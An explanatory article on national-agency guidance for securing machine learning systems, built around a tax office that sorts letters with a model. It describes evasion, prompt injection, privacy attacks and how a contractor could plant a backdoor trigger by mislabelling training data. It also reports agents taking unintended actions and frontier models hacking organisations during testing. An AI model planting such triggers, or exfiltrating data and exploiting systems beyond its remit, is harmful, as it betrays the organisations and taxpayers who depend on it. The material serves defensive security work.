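# Government guidance and tooling for secure machine learning development and deployment

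## Machine learning systems, how they are attacked, and who gives the advice

Government guidance on secure machine learning is the advice that national cyber-security agencies publish for people who build, buy or run software containing a model that learned its behaviour from data. Its purpose is to stop attackers from corrupting, stealing or misusing such systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its first machine learning security principles in August 2022 and has since published several joint documents with agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Some governments also write software to track models and control who may deploy them. The clearest public example is Bailo, a model registry from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs.

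### Models, training and use

A machine learning (ML) system is software in which at least one component, the model, learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a wider term for computer systems that perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence. According to the NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, almost all AI in current use relies on ML techniques, and the agencies often use the two terms interchangeably.

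A model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers those calculations use. A large model has billions of weights. The developer sets them by training, which means running an example through the model, measuring how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeating this over many examples. If f(x; w) is the model's output for an input x when its weights are w, training is a search for the w that minimizes the average loss over a dataset D. Afterwards, the developer normally freezes w and runs the model on new inputs, a stage called inference. Some systems keep adjusting w after release based on what happens in operation, which is called continual learning.

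Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that starts from already trained weights. It is the common way to adapt a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer text. An LLM produces its output piece by piece, using the probabilities it computes for what comes next. Teams that regularly train, test, release and monitor models tend to automate the work, and the practices and tools they use are called MLOps (machine learning operations).

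A tax office, for example, might download an openly available LLM, fine-tune it on old letters and their replies, and use it to sort incoming post and draft answers for a clerk to check. The company that trained the original model is a provider because it supplies part of the system. The tax office is an operator because it runs the system for its own purposes, and by fine-tuning the model it also takes on some of a provider's work.

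### What attackers do to a model

Security engineers describe harm to a computer system in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. It fails if the tax office's model puts one taxpayer's bank details into a draft reply to another. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or behaviour without permission, so it fails if an outsider tampers with the model to make it file certain complaints as junk. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, and an attacker could disrupt it by sending a flood of enormous letters that stalls the sorting. The NCSC asks designers to consider each property for the model and then for the system around it, since a model is often one component among many.

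Machine learning models are harder to secure than ordinary programs because engineers cannot inspect them in the same way. Kate S, the NCSC's data science research lead, explained why when the NCSC released its *Principles for the security of machine learning* in 2022. Infosecurity Magazine reported her explanation in *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*. Software security depends on understanding how a component works, so that its owner can test it, find the weaknesses and fix or accept them. A model's internal logic comes from data, and it is often difficult or impossible to establish why it produces a given output. Testing cannot make up for this, because there may be billions of possible inputs. With continual learning, a new version that needs a fresh assessment may appear several times a day.

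In its current principles the NCSC names three families of attack: evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Extraction belongs to the privacy family.

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for an input that makes the deployed model go wrong, without changing its weights. The law firm Baker Botts, summarising an American classification of attacks, gives the example of markings on a stop sign that lead an autonomous vehicle to treat it as a speed-limit sign. Similarly, someone writing to the tax office might add phrases to a letter that cause a model to misclassify it. The weakness lies in where the weights draw the line between kinds of input, so it can exist even when the code runs exactly as its author intended. An ordinary software bug, by contrast, is a mistake in the code that a programmer can find and correct. Retraining on the inputs that fooled the model moves the line, but other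 bad inputs may remain. The NCSC also counts prompt injection as evasion, in which text supplied as data acts on an LLM as an instruction.

Poisoning happens earlier, in the dataset D. Anyone who can add or alter training examples can influence the weights that training produces. The model may then perform worse overall, fail on a particular input, or contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that the attacker can use later. Baker Botts gives the example of a chatbot that picks up inappropriate language because an attacker slipped many instances of it into the training conversations. The tax office is exposed to this because members of the public wrote half of its training data. A reviewer can find an ordinary bug by reading source code, but a poisoned model can run on flawless code. Deleting the bad examples after training does not repair the weights. The attacker also doesn't need to control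 much of the data. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a 2023 post by Martin R on the NCSC's blog, points to work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on poisoning extremely large models through a very small part of their training data.

Privacy attacks go through the model's normal interface. The attacker sends repeated or carefully chosen queries and uses the outputs f(x; w) to infer the model's weights or its training data. In model extraction, the attacker estimates the weights w or builds a working copy of the model. In data extraction, the attacker targets the training data D. The NCSC distinguishes two forms of data extraction: membership inference, which establishes whether a given record was in the training data, and model inversion, which recovers samples of the data. For example, a person with access to the tax office's drafting tool might type the opening of a typical hardship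 letter and get back a real taxpayer's name and debts. The attacker may have permission to send every query in a privacy attack, whereas an intruder who exploits an ordinary bug usually gets past some control, such as a login check.

ML tools still have many ordinary software bugs. Martin R describes a fault that researchers found in March 2023 in MLflow, a tool for managing models through their life cycle. It allowed a remote attacker to read any file on the machine running the MLflow server. The developers fixed it quickly, and users then had to install the new version. This cycle of discovery, patch and update works much better for the software around a model than for the model itself.

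The MLflow fault could count as "adversarial machine learning", the usual technical name for attacks on ML, if the term is defined broadly, as it is in the joint guidelines of November 2023. In the version hosted by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2023), the term covers attacks on basic weaknesses in any ML component, including hardware, software, workflows and the supply chain.

### The NCSC's 2026 vocabulary

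The NCSC drew the boundary more tightly in a 2026 paper on adversarial attacks. As Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* recounts, the agency now reserves the term for attacks on vulnerabilities specific to the architecture, training or operation of ML models, and separates these from broader cyberattacks. It names seven classes. Going by their names, they cover roughly the following:

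- model characterisation: finding out what kind of model a system uses and how it behaves
- model inversion: recovering training data from a model
- training data poisoning: tampering with the examples
- malicious model training: corrupting the training process itself, or training a model to misbehave on purpose
- model input manipulation: crafting inputs, as in evasion
- model artifact manipulation: altering the stored model, for instance its file of weights
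- model hardware attacks: attacking the chips on which the model runs

The NCSC then maps these classes against eight possible attacker goals, including scouting a target, making the model perform worse, using up its owner's resources, planting hidden behaviour, escaping detection, stealing data and getting further into the surrounding system.

The main improvement is the separation of an attack's method from its goal. The older term "evasion" combined the two, implying that attackers craft inputs only to get past a classifier. A hostile letter to the tax office might do that, but it might also run up the computing bill or serve as a first step into the case-management system, and each goal calls for a different defence. The longer list also covers an attacker who replaces the file of weights on a server without touching the training data or the query interface. However, according to Digital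 Watch, the NCSC considers many of the dedicated defences immature or not widely deployed, and wants more research, particularly on hardware attacks and malicious training.

American documents use a different scheme. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), a taxonomy published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists four main types of attack: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. Abuse roughly means that an attacker uses a working system for purposes its owner never intended. A new edition of the taxonomy (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is in draft and open for comment until 18 December 2026. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, or agents, in which an LLM plans and acts through tools with little human intervention between steps. The British and American lists only partly overlap, so anyone who works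 from both has to translate between them.

### The agencies and their powers

Most of the joint advice comes from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The NCSC is the British member's defensive arm. It advises government, companies and the public and helps them through serious incidents, but it cannot fine an organisation for ignoring its advice. It also tries to steer research. In October 2026 it announced an AI chapter in its research problem book, a collection of questions it would like researchers to take up.

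Its counterparts in three of the other countries are also housed in intelligence agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) combines signals intelligence with cyber security, and has issued guidance on ML supply chains (ASD (2025)) and on the "harness", the software that connects an agent's model to tools (ASD). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment, and its newest advice includes *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). New Zealand's NCSC is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau and published the partners' joint appeal of June 2026, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. This arrangement lets defenders work close to people who break into systems professionally. It also gives each parent agency two missions that can conflict, because the agency may want to leave a flaw unfixed so that it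 can use it for intelligence.

The United States divides the work among agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but its security guidance to private companies is voluntary. CISA therefore depends on goodwill and on its staff, and it is short of staff. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, described it in October as still recovering from major workforce cuts and promising deeper partnerships. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and has authority over the security of national security systems, the networks that carry classified, military and intelligence work. Its AI centre and partners issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 and *AI Data Security* in May 2025. Outside national security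 systems, the NSA can only recommend practices. In their October 2026 announcement of joint guidance on incidents during model training and evaluation, NSA (2026) and the other agencies "strongly encourage" every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices.

Outside the Five Eyes, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), France's national cyber-security agency (ANSSI) and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) all endorsed the 2023 guidelines. All three are civilian bodies with legal powers over operators of critical infrastructure. Their general advice on AI is not binding, but they can enforce the law on some of the organisations that read it.

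On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that executive agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, while CISA keeps its name.

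The order changes only the label, because it defines Super Intelligence using the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition would include the tax office's letter-sorter. AI companies typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but a US security document with the phrase in its title may concern quite modest software. Giella also found agencies mixing the old and new terms on the same web page, so it helps to search for American guidance under both.

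### Safety institutes and regulators

A cyber-security agency works out how a system's owner can keep attackers out or limit the damage they do. An AI safety institute examines what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it acts as its developers intend. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, does this for the most advanced models. A regulator enforces the law. If the tax office's model leaked taxpayers' letters, the cyber-security agency would help the office contain the breach, and the data-protection regulator could penalise it for the leak. A safety institute would probably take little interest unless the fault lay in a leading model that many others were using.

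Agents are making safety and security harder to separate. The October 2026 guidance, which the NSA and CISA worked on with NIST's centre, covers what the NSA calls control incidents, in which an agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. These incidents can happen without an outside attacker. But an organisation's defenders already handle the harms the NSA lists, such as moving sensitive data out of the organisation or exploiting a vulnerability to gain access, when a human intruder causes them, so it makes sense for them to prepare for agents causing them too.

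### The main documents

All the documents below come from the agencies already described, except the UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published.

| Date | Publisher or source | Document | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | NCSC | *Principles for the security of machine learning* | First UK principles |
| November 2023 | NCSC, CISA and partners; also on the site of ASD | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | Joint international guidelines |
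| January 2024 | Vassilev and colleagues, for NIST | *Adversarial Machine Learning* | Taxonomy of attacks |
| April 2024 | NSA, CISA and partners | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Joint advice for operators |
| 2024 | NCSC | *Machine learning principles* | Revised UK principles |
| January 2025 | UK government | *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* | Voluntary code |
| May 2025 | NSA, CISA and partners | *AI Data Security* | Joint advice on data |
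| October 2025 | ASD | Guidance on AI and ML supply chains | Advice on suppliers and components |
| June 2026 | Five Eyes agency leaders, via NCSC NZ | Call to action on AI preparedness | Joint statement |
| July 2026 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | *Careful adoption of agentic AI* | Advice on agents |
| 2026 | NCSC, as reported by Digital Watch | Paper on adversarial attacks | Attack vocabulary |
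| 2026 | ASD | Guidance on agentic AI harnesses | Advice on agents |
| October 2026 | NSA, CISA, NIST's centre and others | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* | Joint advice on incidents |
| October 2026 | NCSC | AI chapter of the research problem book | Research agenda |
| November 2026 | Hamin and colleagues, for NIST | *Adversarial Machine Learning*, new edition | Draft taxonomy |

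### What counts as a government-built platform

A government-built platform does in software some of the work that guidance leaves to the reader. The term here means software that a public body writes, or commissions and controls, to record, review, test, host or release ML models. Bailo qualifies, and would still qualify if a private company ran a copy, because the definition depends on who built the software. A commercial model registry that a ministry rents does not qualify. Many systems run a department's own code on a company's cloud. These count if the department's code handles the models' records, tests or approvals, but not if the department has only bought computing time.

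## Secure by design across the life of a system

Secure by design means treating security as a core requirement from the first design decision to the system's retirement. CISA, the NCSC and their partners first set out the idea for software in general. They ask manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, to be radically transparent, and to make security a priority for business leaders. In November 2023 they applied the idea to machine learning in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*.

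Secure by default is the narrower idea that users should get the safest settings without having to choose them. NCSC and CISA would ideally like the most secure setting to be the only one. If the tax office's drafting tool can send replies without a clerk's approval, a secure default turns that feature off, and a stricter design leaves it out. Good defaults can't fix a badly designed system, because a tool with the right settings may still run on a poisoned model.

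Adding protection after launch, rather than designing it in, works badly when the fault lies in a model's weights. If the tax office fine-tunes its model on letters that still contain names and debts, it can later add a filter that searches drafts for personal details. But the details may remain in the weights, and the filter could miss them in a draft. To repair the model properly, the office has to clean the letters and train again from the original weights. The NCSC similarly warns that work begun in a loosely secured research environment can create vulnerabilities that are hard to remove when the model moves into production. The agencies accept that secure by design takes significant resources but argue that it prevents costly redesigns later, though they give no figures for the saving.

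AI safety in the wider sense includes harm that a system causes without being attacked. NCSC and CISA call cyber security a necessary precondition for safety, privacy and fairness, but their guidelines leave out safety and fairness tests. A drafting tool that no outsider can tamper with might still write harsher replies to people whose English is poor, and a security review could miss it. However, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that ministers want to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, which would bring some of this wider harm into security legislation. The proposal follows several cases in which leading models hacked organisations during testing.

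### The two founding documents

The guidelines appeared less than four weeks after the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted in early November 2023. In the NCSC's launch post, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W noted the summit's emphasis on secure by design and promised that the NCSC and CISA would review the guidelines regularly. Another 21 agencies and ministries signed them. Information Age's *NCSC releases guidelines for secure AI development* puts the number of countries at 18, including the G7 members. Chile, Nigeria, South Korea and Singapore are also on the list. Seventeen companies and research bodies contributed, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some of the companies given the most responsibility under the guidelines helped write them.

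*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from the NCSC and CISA, is mainly for providers, whether they use a hosted model or reach one through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The two agencies also urge managers, data scientists and the people who own an organisation's risks to read it. It contains 17 short guidelines covering four stages of a system's life. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* are more detailed and are for anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system with an ML component. The 15 principles are grouped into five parts, and for each one the NCSC gives goals, reasons and ways to carry it out.

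| Stage | NCSC and CISA, 2023 | NCSC, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness, threat modelling, system design, model choice | Staff awareness, threat modelling, limiting what attackers learn, analysing vulnerabilities |
| Development | Supply chain, assets, documentation, technical debt | Supply chain, infrastructure, life cycle of models and data, model choice |
| Deployment | Infrastructure, model protection, incident plans, responsible release, ease of safe use | Protecting information about the model, monitoring users |
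| Operation | Monitoring behaviour and inputs, updates, sharing lessons | Continual learning, cleaning inputs, handling incidents and vulnerabilities |
| End of life | No separate stage | Decommissioning, sharing lessons |

The first edition, from August 2022, had 16 principles. According to DataGuidance's *UK*, a summary of the May 2024 update, the NCSC added coverage of risks to LLMs, strengthened the material on supply chains and life cycles, and put more emphasis on security by design. It also added separate principles for input cleaning and incident handling. The update dropped a useful table from the 2022 edition that directed ML practitioners, senior decision makers and IT security staff to the principles most relevant to each group.

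Neither edition specifically covers reinforcement learning (RL). In the kind of training described earlier, the dataset D supplies the desired outputs. In RL, the model produces an output y for an input x, a reward function r(x, y) scores it, and the developer's software adjusts the weights w to make high-scoring outputs more likely, with the aim of maximising the average reward over the model's own outputs. The model generates much of the training material during training, so nobody can vet it all beforehand.

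The NCSC says it excluded RL because developers build RL systems in a fundamentally different way. In 2022 it said that further security measures "may be necessary" for RL, and by 2024 it considered them likely to be required. The gap matters more now that developers train leading LLMs extensively with RL, often on tasks that involve using tools. An attacker can change a model's behaviour without touching a dataset by altering the reward function or manipulating the human ratings behind it. The environment in which the model acts during training also needs containment. Guidance from the NCSC and CISA covers all types of ML but gives no separate advice on RL. The American-led guidance of October 2026 on incidents during training and evaluation addresses some of these issues.

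For the tax office, the exclusion mostly concerns what happened before it downloaded the model. The office's own fine-tuning on old replies is ordinary training. But if it later rewarded the model whenever a clerk sent a draft unchanged, it would be using RL, with rewards that depend on the decisions of hurried clerks.

### Staff awareness and threat modelling

The NCSC begins with awareness because data-science courses do not always teach security. It cites research showing that many ML practitioners do not know the weaknesses of their algorithms or lack the tools to assess them. It also worries about people who use low-code tools and don't think of themselves as developers, such as a tax-office manager who sets up letter categories by dragging boxes on a screen. It recommends training, with security reviews in each round of development. It also wants leaders to support and fund this work,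 because training does little good if the team has no time or authority to apply it.

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how, and with what consequences. The NCSC suggests starting with a rough one and refining it during development. Designers consider losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They also consider what would happen if the error rate suddenly rose and how anyone would notice, since they cannot rely on the model to flag its own errors. The NCSC and CISA also ask the team to consider harm to users and wider society, and to document its decisions.

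The NCSC recommends several public catalogues of possible attacks, including MITRE ATLAS (a knowledge base of observed and demonstrated attacks on ML systems) and the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy. The new draft by Hamin classifies attacks by stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which make up much of what a threat model has to record. NIST has also added an index of attacks on agents.

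Assumptions about attackers go out of date quickly. In December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Muncaster reports that British government staff used frontier models at internal hackathons to find more than 400 software flaws in public-sector systems. Attackers can run the same kind of search, so a tax office, for example, should no longer assume that only a skilled specialist could find a flaw in its case-management system.

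A first threat model for the office might look like this:

| Asset | Who might cause harm | What could fail | Design decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old letters used for fine-tuning | A fraudster who wants personal details | A draft reveals another taxpayer's debts | Strip names and numbers before training |
| The sorting of letters | A taxpayer or adviser avoiding scrutiny | A letter reaches the wrong queue | Use a small model that staff can inspect, and let fixed rules override it |
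| Draft replies | Someone who hides an instruction in a letter | The office gives false advice in its own name | Give the model no power to send, and take all figures from the case system |
| The file of weights | An intruder or a dishonest employee | The office unknowingly runs an altered model | Restrict who can replace the file, and check it before loading |
| The service as a whole | Anyone who sends floods of enormous letters | Post piles up | Limit the length of inputs, and keep a manual procedure |
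| Accuracy over time | Nobody: tax law changes | Drafts quote last year's thresholds | Have clerks check a random sample every day |

The office also uses the daily sample to notice a rise in errors. Suppose it receives 10,000 letters a day, clerks re-sort 200 of them at random, and the model normally misfiles 2 per cent. The clerks expect about four errors in the sample. If the error rate rises to 6 per cent, they expect twelve, which is about four standard deviations above normal, and they would probably notice that day. An attacker who needs only five letters misfiled is much harder to catch. The chance that at least one of the five lands in the sample is about 1 − 0.98⁵, or 10 per cent, and it would look like an ordinary mistake. Sampling can therefore detect a general decline but does little against a targeted attack, so the office also needs controls that apply to every letter.

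### Rules outside the model

The NCSC recommends layers of countermeasures, some of them outside the model. Those outside the model can be expert systems, which follow explicit if-then rules, or decision trees, in which each test determines the next one. Martin R explains that a rules-based system on top of the model can stop it from taking damaging actions even when someone prompts it to. The rules work the same way whatever the model's weights contain. The tax office could send staff every letter that mentions a death, whichever category the model chose, and block any draft containing an account number that does not appear in the open case. An engineer can read and test both rules.

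The NCSC also suggests subjective logic, a form of probabilistic reasoning that keeps track of uncertainty. It splits an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, where b + d + u = 1. One letter may have b = d = 0.5 because the evidence that it is a complaint is evenly balanced. Another may have u close to 1 because the system has never seen anything like it. A plain probability of 0.5 could describe both letters, although the unfamiliar one probably needs a specialist. Getting a trustworthy value for u is difficult, since a crafted input can make a model confidently wrong.

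Restricting a model's effect on the wider system may also limit its benefits, as the NCSC acknowledged in 2022. If the rules send half the post to clerks, the tax office saves much less time. Rules also catch only the failures that somebody can define precisely. A rule that checks for forbidden words or numbers would miss a fluent paragraph that misstates who qualifies for a tax relief. Only the clerk could then catch the error before it reaches the taxpayer, and a clerk who has approved hundreds of good drafts may no longer be reading closely.

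### Red teaming and review before release

In cyber security, red teaming means playing the part of an attacker to find out how a system fails. Some large technology companies have dedicated AI red teams. The NCSC accepts that many organisations cannot afford one and asks them to adopt a "red teaming mindset" instead. Their developers think through how they would attack their own system, both at regular intervals and whenever they make an important design decision. The 2022 edition suggests using flow diagrams to do this before the system is built. The NCSC wrote that edition by red teaming a generic ML workflow.

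The NCSC expects the best results from a team with mixed skills. At the tax office, a data scientist might worry about the model's weights, while a clerk might point out that large accountancy firms send hundreds of letters from a single template, so if the system missorts one, it will missort them all.

A team's report that it thought like an attacker is weak evidence, because a team that made little effort could report the same. Automated tools such as Microsoft's Counterfit and the open-source library CleverHans produce firmer evidence by running known attacks against a model and measuring how often they succeed. But a good score applies only to the attacks in the tool, and the NCSC says that researchers regularly demonstrate new ones. The tools are most useful for checking that a new version of a model is no weaker than the last.

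The NCSC also recommends a formal security review before a model goes into production. The NCSC and CISA advise providers to release a system only after evaluations such as benchmarking and red teaming, and to tell users clearly about its known limitations. The agencies do not set a pass mark, so each organisation decides how much risk it will accept.

Deciding what counts as a release is also hard. NCSC and CISA point out that changing the data, the model or the prompts can change a system's behaviour, and they want providers to treat major updates like new versions. The NCSC says the same of a model retrained in operation. If the tax office rewords its standing instructions to the LLM every week, it can't hold a full review each time. It could run a fixed set of test letters after every small change and keep the full review for retraining, but it would have to decide for itself which changes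 need the full review.

### A model no more complex than the task

A model's capacity is the complexity of the behaviour it can express, which depends on its architecture and number of weights. A model with too little capacity performs poorly on new inputs. One with too much for its dataset may perform well but be easier to exploit. The NCSC gives three reasons: it is more likely to memorise training data, it has more room for hidden malware, and it behaves unreliably on more kinds of input because the training data never covered them. The NCSC therefore advises developers to start with classical, easily interpreted methods and to choose a neural network only when the requirements justify it.

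NCSC and CISA advise developers to first make sure that AI is the right way to do the job. But the NCSC's research lead, Kate S, says in UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for security in machine learning* that there can be wider risks in not using ML where it is appropriate.

The tax office needs different models for sorting letters and drafting replies. A simple linear classifier can sort letters into 20 categories using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. For each category, it needs one weight per word plus a constant, which makes 20 × 10,001 = 200,020 weights. Staff can list the words that push a letter towards "complaint". The classifier outputs only a category, so it cannot write out a taxpayer's name. Only drafting replies requires an LLM with billions of weights. If the office keeps the two models separate, an attacker who manipulates the LLM cannot use it to misfile letters.

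A simple model isn't necessarily harder to fool. An adviser who guesses that the word "refund" leads to a faster queue can put it in every letter. Readable weights help the office find and correct this weakness, but if the weights leak, they help the adviser too. An LLM might also sort more accurately, and the NCSC acknowledges that interpretability can reduce predictive power. The office would have to test both models on ordinary letters and on letters written to deceive them.

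The advice on capacity fits downloaded models less well. The NCSC's rules of thumb, such as 1,000 images per class in computer vision, suit a developer who chooses a model's size to match a dataset. The company that built the LLM chose its size long before the tax office collected any letters. The office could prune the model, which means removing unnecessary weights after training, but the NCSC warns that pruning can affect performance and that most work on it is academic. Picking the smallest available LLM that passes the office's tests is probably more practical.

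### Why providers should carry the burden

The most ambitious claim in the 2023 guidelines is about responsibility. The argument runs as follows:

1. Providers increasingly build AI systems from software, data, models and services that other organisations supply.
2. Users of these components, including companies that build them into their own products, usually lack the visibility or expertise to understand, evaluate or address the risks.
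3. The provider of a component is better placed to reduce those risks.
4. Whoever is best placed to reduce a risk should be responsible for it.
5. Providers of AI components should therefore take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain.

NCSC and CISA state the premises about supply chains and about users, but leave the other two implicit. They want providers to build in controls, make the safest option the default, and supply good audit logs at no extra charge. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what risk they are accepting and advise them on how to use the component securely.

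The claim about users is plausible. The tax office cannot see the data behind the LLM it downloaded, and one repair by the model's developer could protect thousands of organisations. The claim that the provider is better placed is only partly true. Model developers often can't explain their models' behaviour either, and they don't know whether a clerk will check each draft or the system will send it automatically. The duty to inform also fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because users who cannot evaluate a risk are in no position to accept it, even after being told about it. A warning is useful only if the user can act on it, as with "do not connect this model to a system that sends letters".

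Fine-tuning makes it harder to divide responsibility. NCSC and CISA define a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The tax office meets that definition if it runs the letter system under its own name. But the agencies also treat providers that incorporate an external component as users who need protection. The company that made the LLM therefore has a responsibility to help the office, which has the same responsibility to its clerks and to taxpayers.

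Some faults are easy to assign. The office is responsible if a draft reveals a name from the old letters, because only the office saw them, and the company is responsible if the downloaded weights contained a backdoor. Responsibility is harder to assign if the company trained its model to refuse requests for personal data, and fine-tuning on thousands of helpful replies made it stop refusing. The company's tests were accurate for the weights it released, and the office's letters were harmless in themselves. Only the office can test the fine-tuned model, because no one else has it, but the office probably has less expertise than the company.

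The best reading of the argument is therefore that responsibility should depend on what each party knows and controls. The company should publish its security tests in a form that others can rerun after fine-tuning, and the office should rerun them. The argument is still weakest for taxpayers, who didn't choose the system and can't take their tax affairs to another office. Telling them about the risks does not make them willing to bear those risks, so the office has to reduce the risks itself or stop using the system in ways that create them.

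### Ordinary cyber security or a new discipline

The agencies' publications support two views of how new the security problems of ML are. One is that an ML system is software, and most of its problems come from neglecting well-known practices. Martin R wrote in 2023 that good cyber security hygiene "remains the best way to protect all systems", with or without ML components. In one of his examples, from December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public code repository under the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a popular ML framework, and many users installed it by mistake. The attack did not depend on how models learn. GCHQ likewise says in *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with BCS, that the NCSC builds on its long-standing cyber expertise "rather than treating AI as an isolated technology".

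The other view is that ML needs its own methods. NCSC and CISA say developers must consider "novel security vulnerabilities" alongside standard threats. According to Digital Watch's summary of its 2026 paper on adversarial attacks, the NCSC calls standard controls foundational but says that weaknesses specific to ML often need dedicated mitigations. Even Martin R conceded that no failsafe measure removes the risk of prompt injection.

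Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* describes a review of more than 9,100 sources published since 2020. The team concluded that more work is needed on how LLMs and other emerging systems change the requirements of secure by design, and on how to verify the integrity of training data. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), the programme for a meeting in Washington in April 2026, included sessions on adapting existing cyber-security tools and identifying challenges unique to AI.

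The two views mostly concern different faults, so they conflict less than they seem to. Familiar methods work for the software around the model, where engineers can patch flaws and sometimes prevent a whole class of them. NCSC and CISA, for example, recommend programming languages that reduce or eliminate known kinds of vulnerability. Developers have no equivalent for evasion or prompt injection. They can make such attacks harder, but they have to assume that some will succeed and limit what the model can do when that happens. Access controls and separation between systems are old ideas, but they matter more for ML because a model is less trustworthy than ordinary software. The hygiene view is right that most organisations should begin with the basics, but even excellent hygiene does not by itself secure a model.

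### The charge of vagueness

When the principles first appeared in 2022, Nigel Cannings, founder of the compliance-technology company Intelligent Voice, told *Tech Monitor* that they were "vague", borrowed much from conventional software security, and offered more of a general direction than a detailed plan. He did not think they were wrong, but he wanted them to say more about the risks. Todd R Weiss, an analyst at Futurum Research, was more positive and expected them to encourage awareness and critical thinking.

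The NCSC says the principles are neither a checklist nor a comprehensive assurance framework (a scheme for grading a system against set requirements). It intends them to cover any kind of data, algorithm or deployment, and expects readers to apply them in proportion to the threats they face. In 2022 the NCSC explained that many academic defences were imperfect or untested outside research. A checklist requiring those defences would have given false confidence.

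This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't fully answer Cannings. Many of the NCSC's goals describe a state of mind, such as "You understand the implications of attacks on your ML model". Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the tax office had met that goal. They would be less likely to disagree about whether it kept access logs for its training environment, which the NCSC also recommends. The advice tends to be most specific where conventional security already has an answer and least specific where the problem is peculiar to ML. Cannings's complaints about vagueness and borrowing therefore both arise largely because there were few proven ML-specific methods to recommend.

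Vague advice is also harder for organisations with few experts to follow. *National Cyber Security Centre publishes machine learning security principles*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the 2022 edition as support for the public sector and large organisations, which are more likely to employ someone who can turn a principle into a technical requirement. The same complaint came up when the government consulted on its later code of practice. The NCSC's slides on the results, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, report that 80 per cent of respondents supported the proposed approach. The main request was for more guidance on how to implement the code, so the government added an implementation guide.

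## Trusting data, models and suppliers

An ML system's supply chain is all the data, labels, models, code and services that it takes from others. Attackers have long exploited the supply chains of ordinary software. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* describes a 2024 case in which people who installed a compromised AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with it. An ML supply chain is wider than that of ordinary software, partly because data and labels determine what a model does, so everyone who writes or labels an example has some influence over the finished system. Some model files also contain executable code, so opening a file of weights may run a stranger's program.

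The tax office's supply chain includes the company that trained its LLM, the people whose web pages it collected, the taxpayers who wrote the old letters, and any contractor who sorted the letters into categories. The office has contracts with very few of them. Faults also spread along the chain. In the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), agencies from the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand warn that bad data can compromise a model and then any other model built on it. They list ten practices for securing data, from tracking its origin to deleting it safely, and discuss three risks in depth: the data supply chain, poisoned data, and drift (real inputs gradually becoming less like the training data).

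The ASD followed in October 2025 with guidance on AI and ML supply chains, and reissued it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries. The new version adds advice on quarantining outside data and testing whether models perform as expected, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Quarantined data stays on an isolated machine until automated tests have checked it for malicious content and signs of poisoning.

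### How poisoned data plants a trigger

A model learns a backdoor the same way it learns everything else. Suppose a dishonest contractor labels letters for the tax office's sorting model, and marks every letter containing a certain odd phrase as "no action needed". Each time one of these letters comes up in training, the software adjusts the model's weights to link the phrase a little more strongly to that label. Honest letters never contain the phrase, so training on them doesn't weaken the link. After release, anyone who knows the phrase can get a letter filed unread, while the model sorts all other post normally.

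Adding clean data may not help much. If D contains N clean examples and k poisoned ones, training minimizes

(1/(N + k)) × (total loss on the clean examples + total loss on the poisoned examples).

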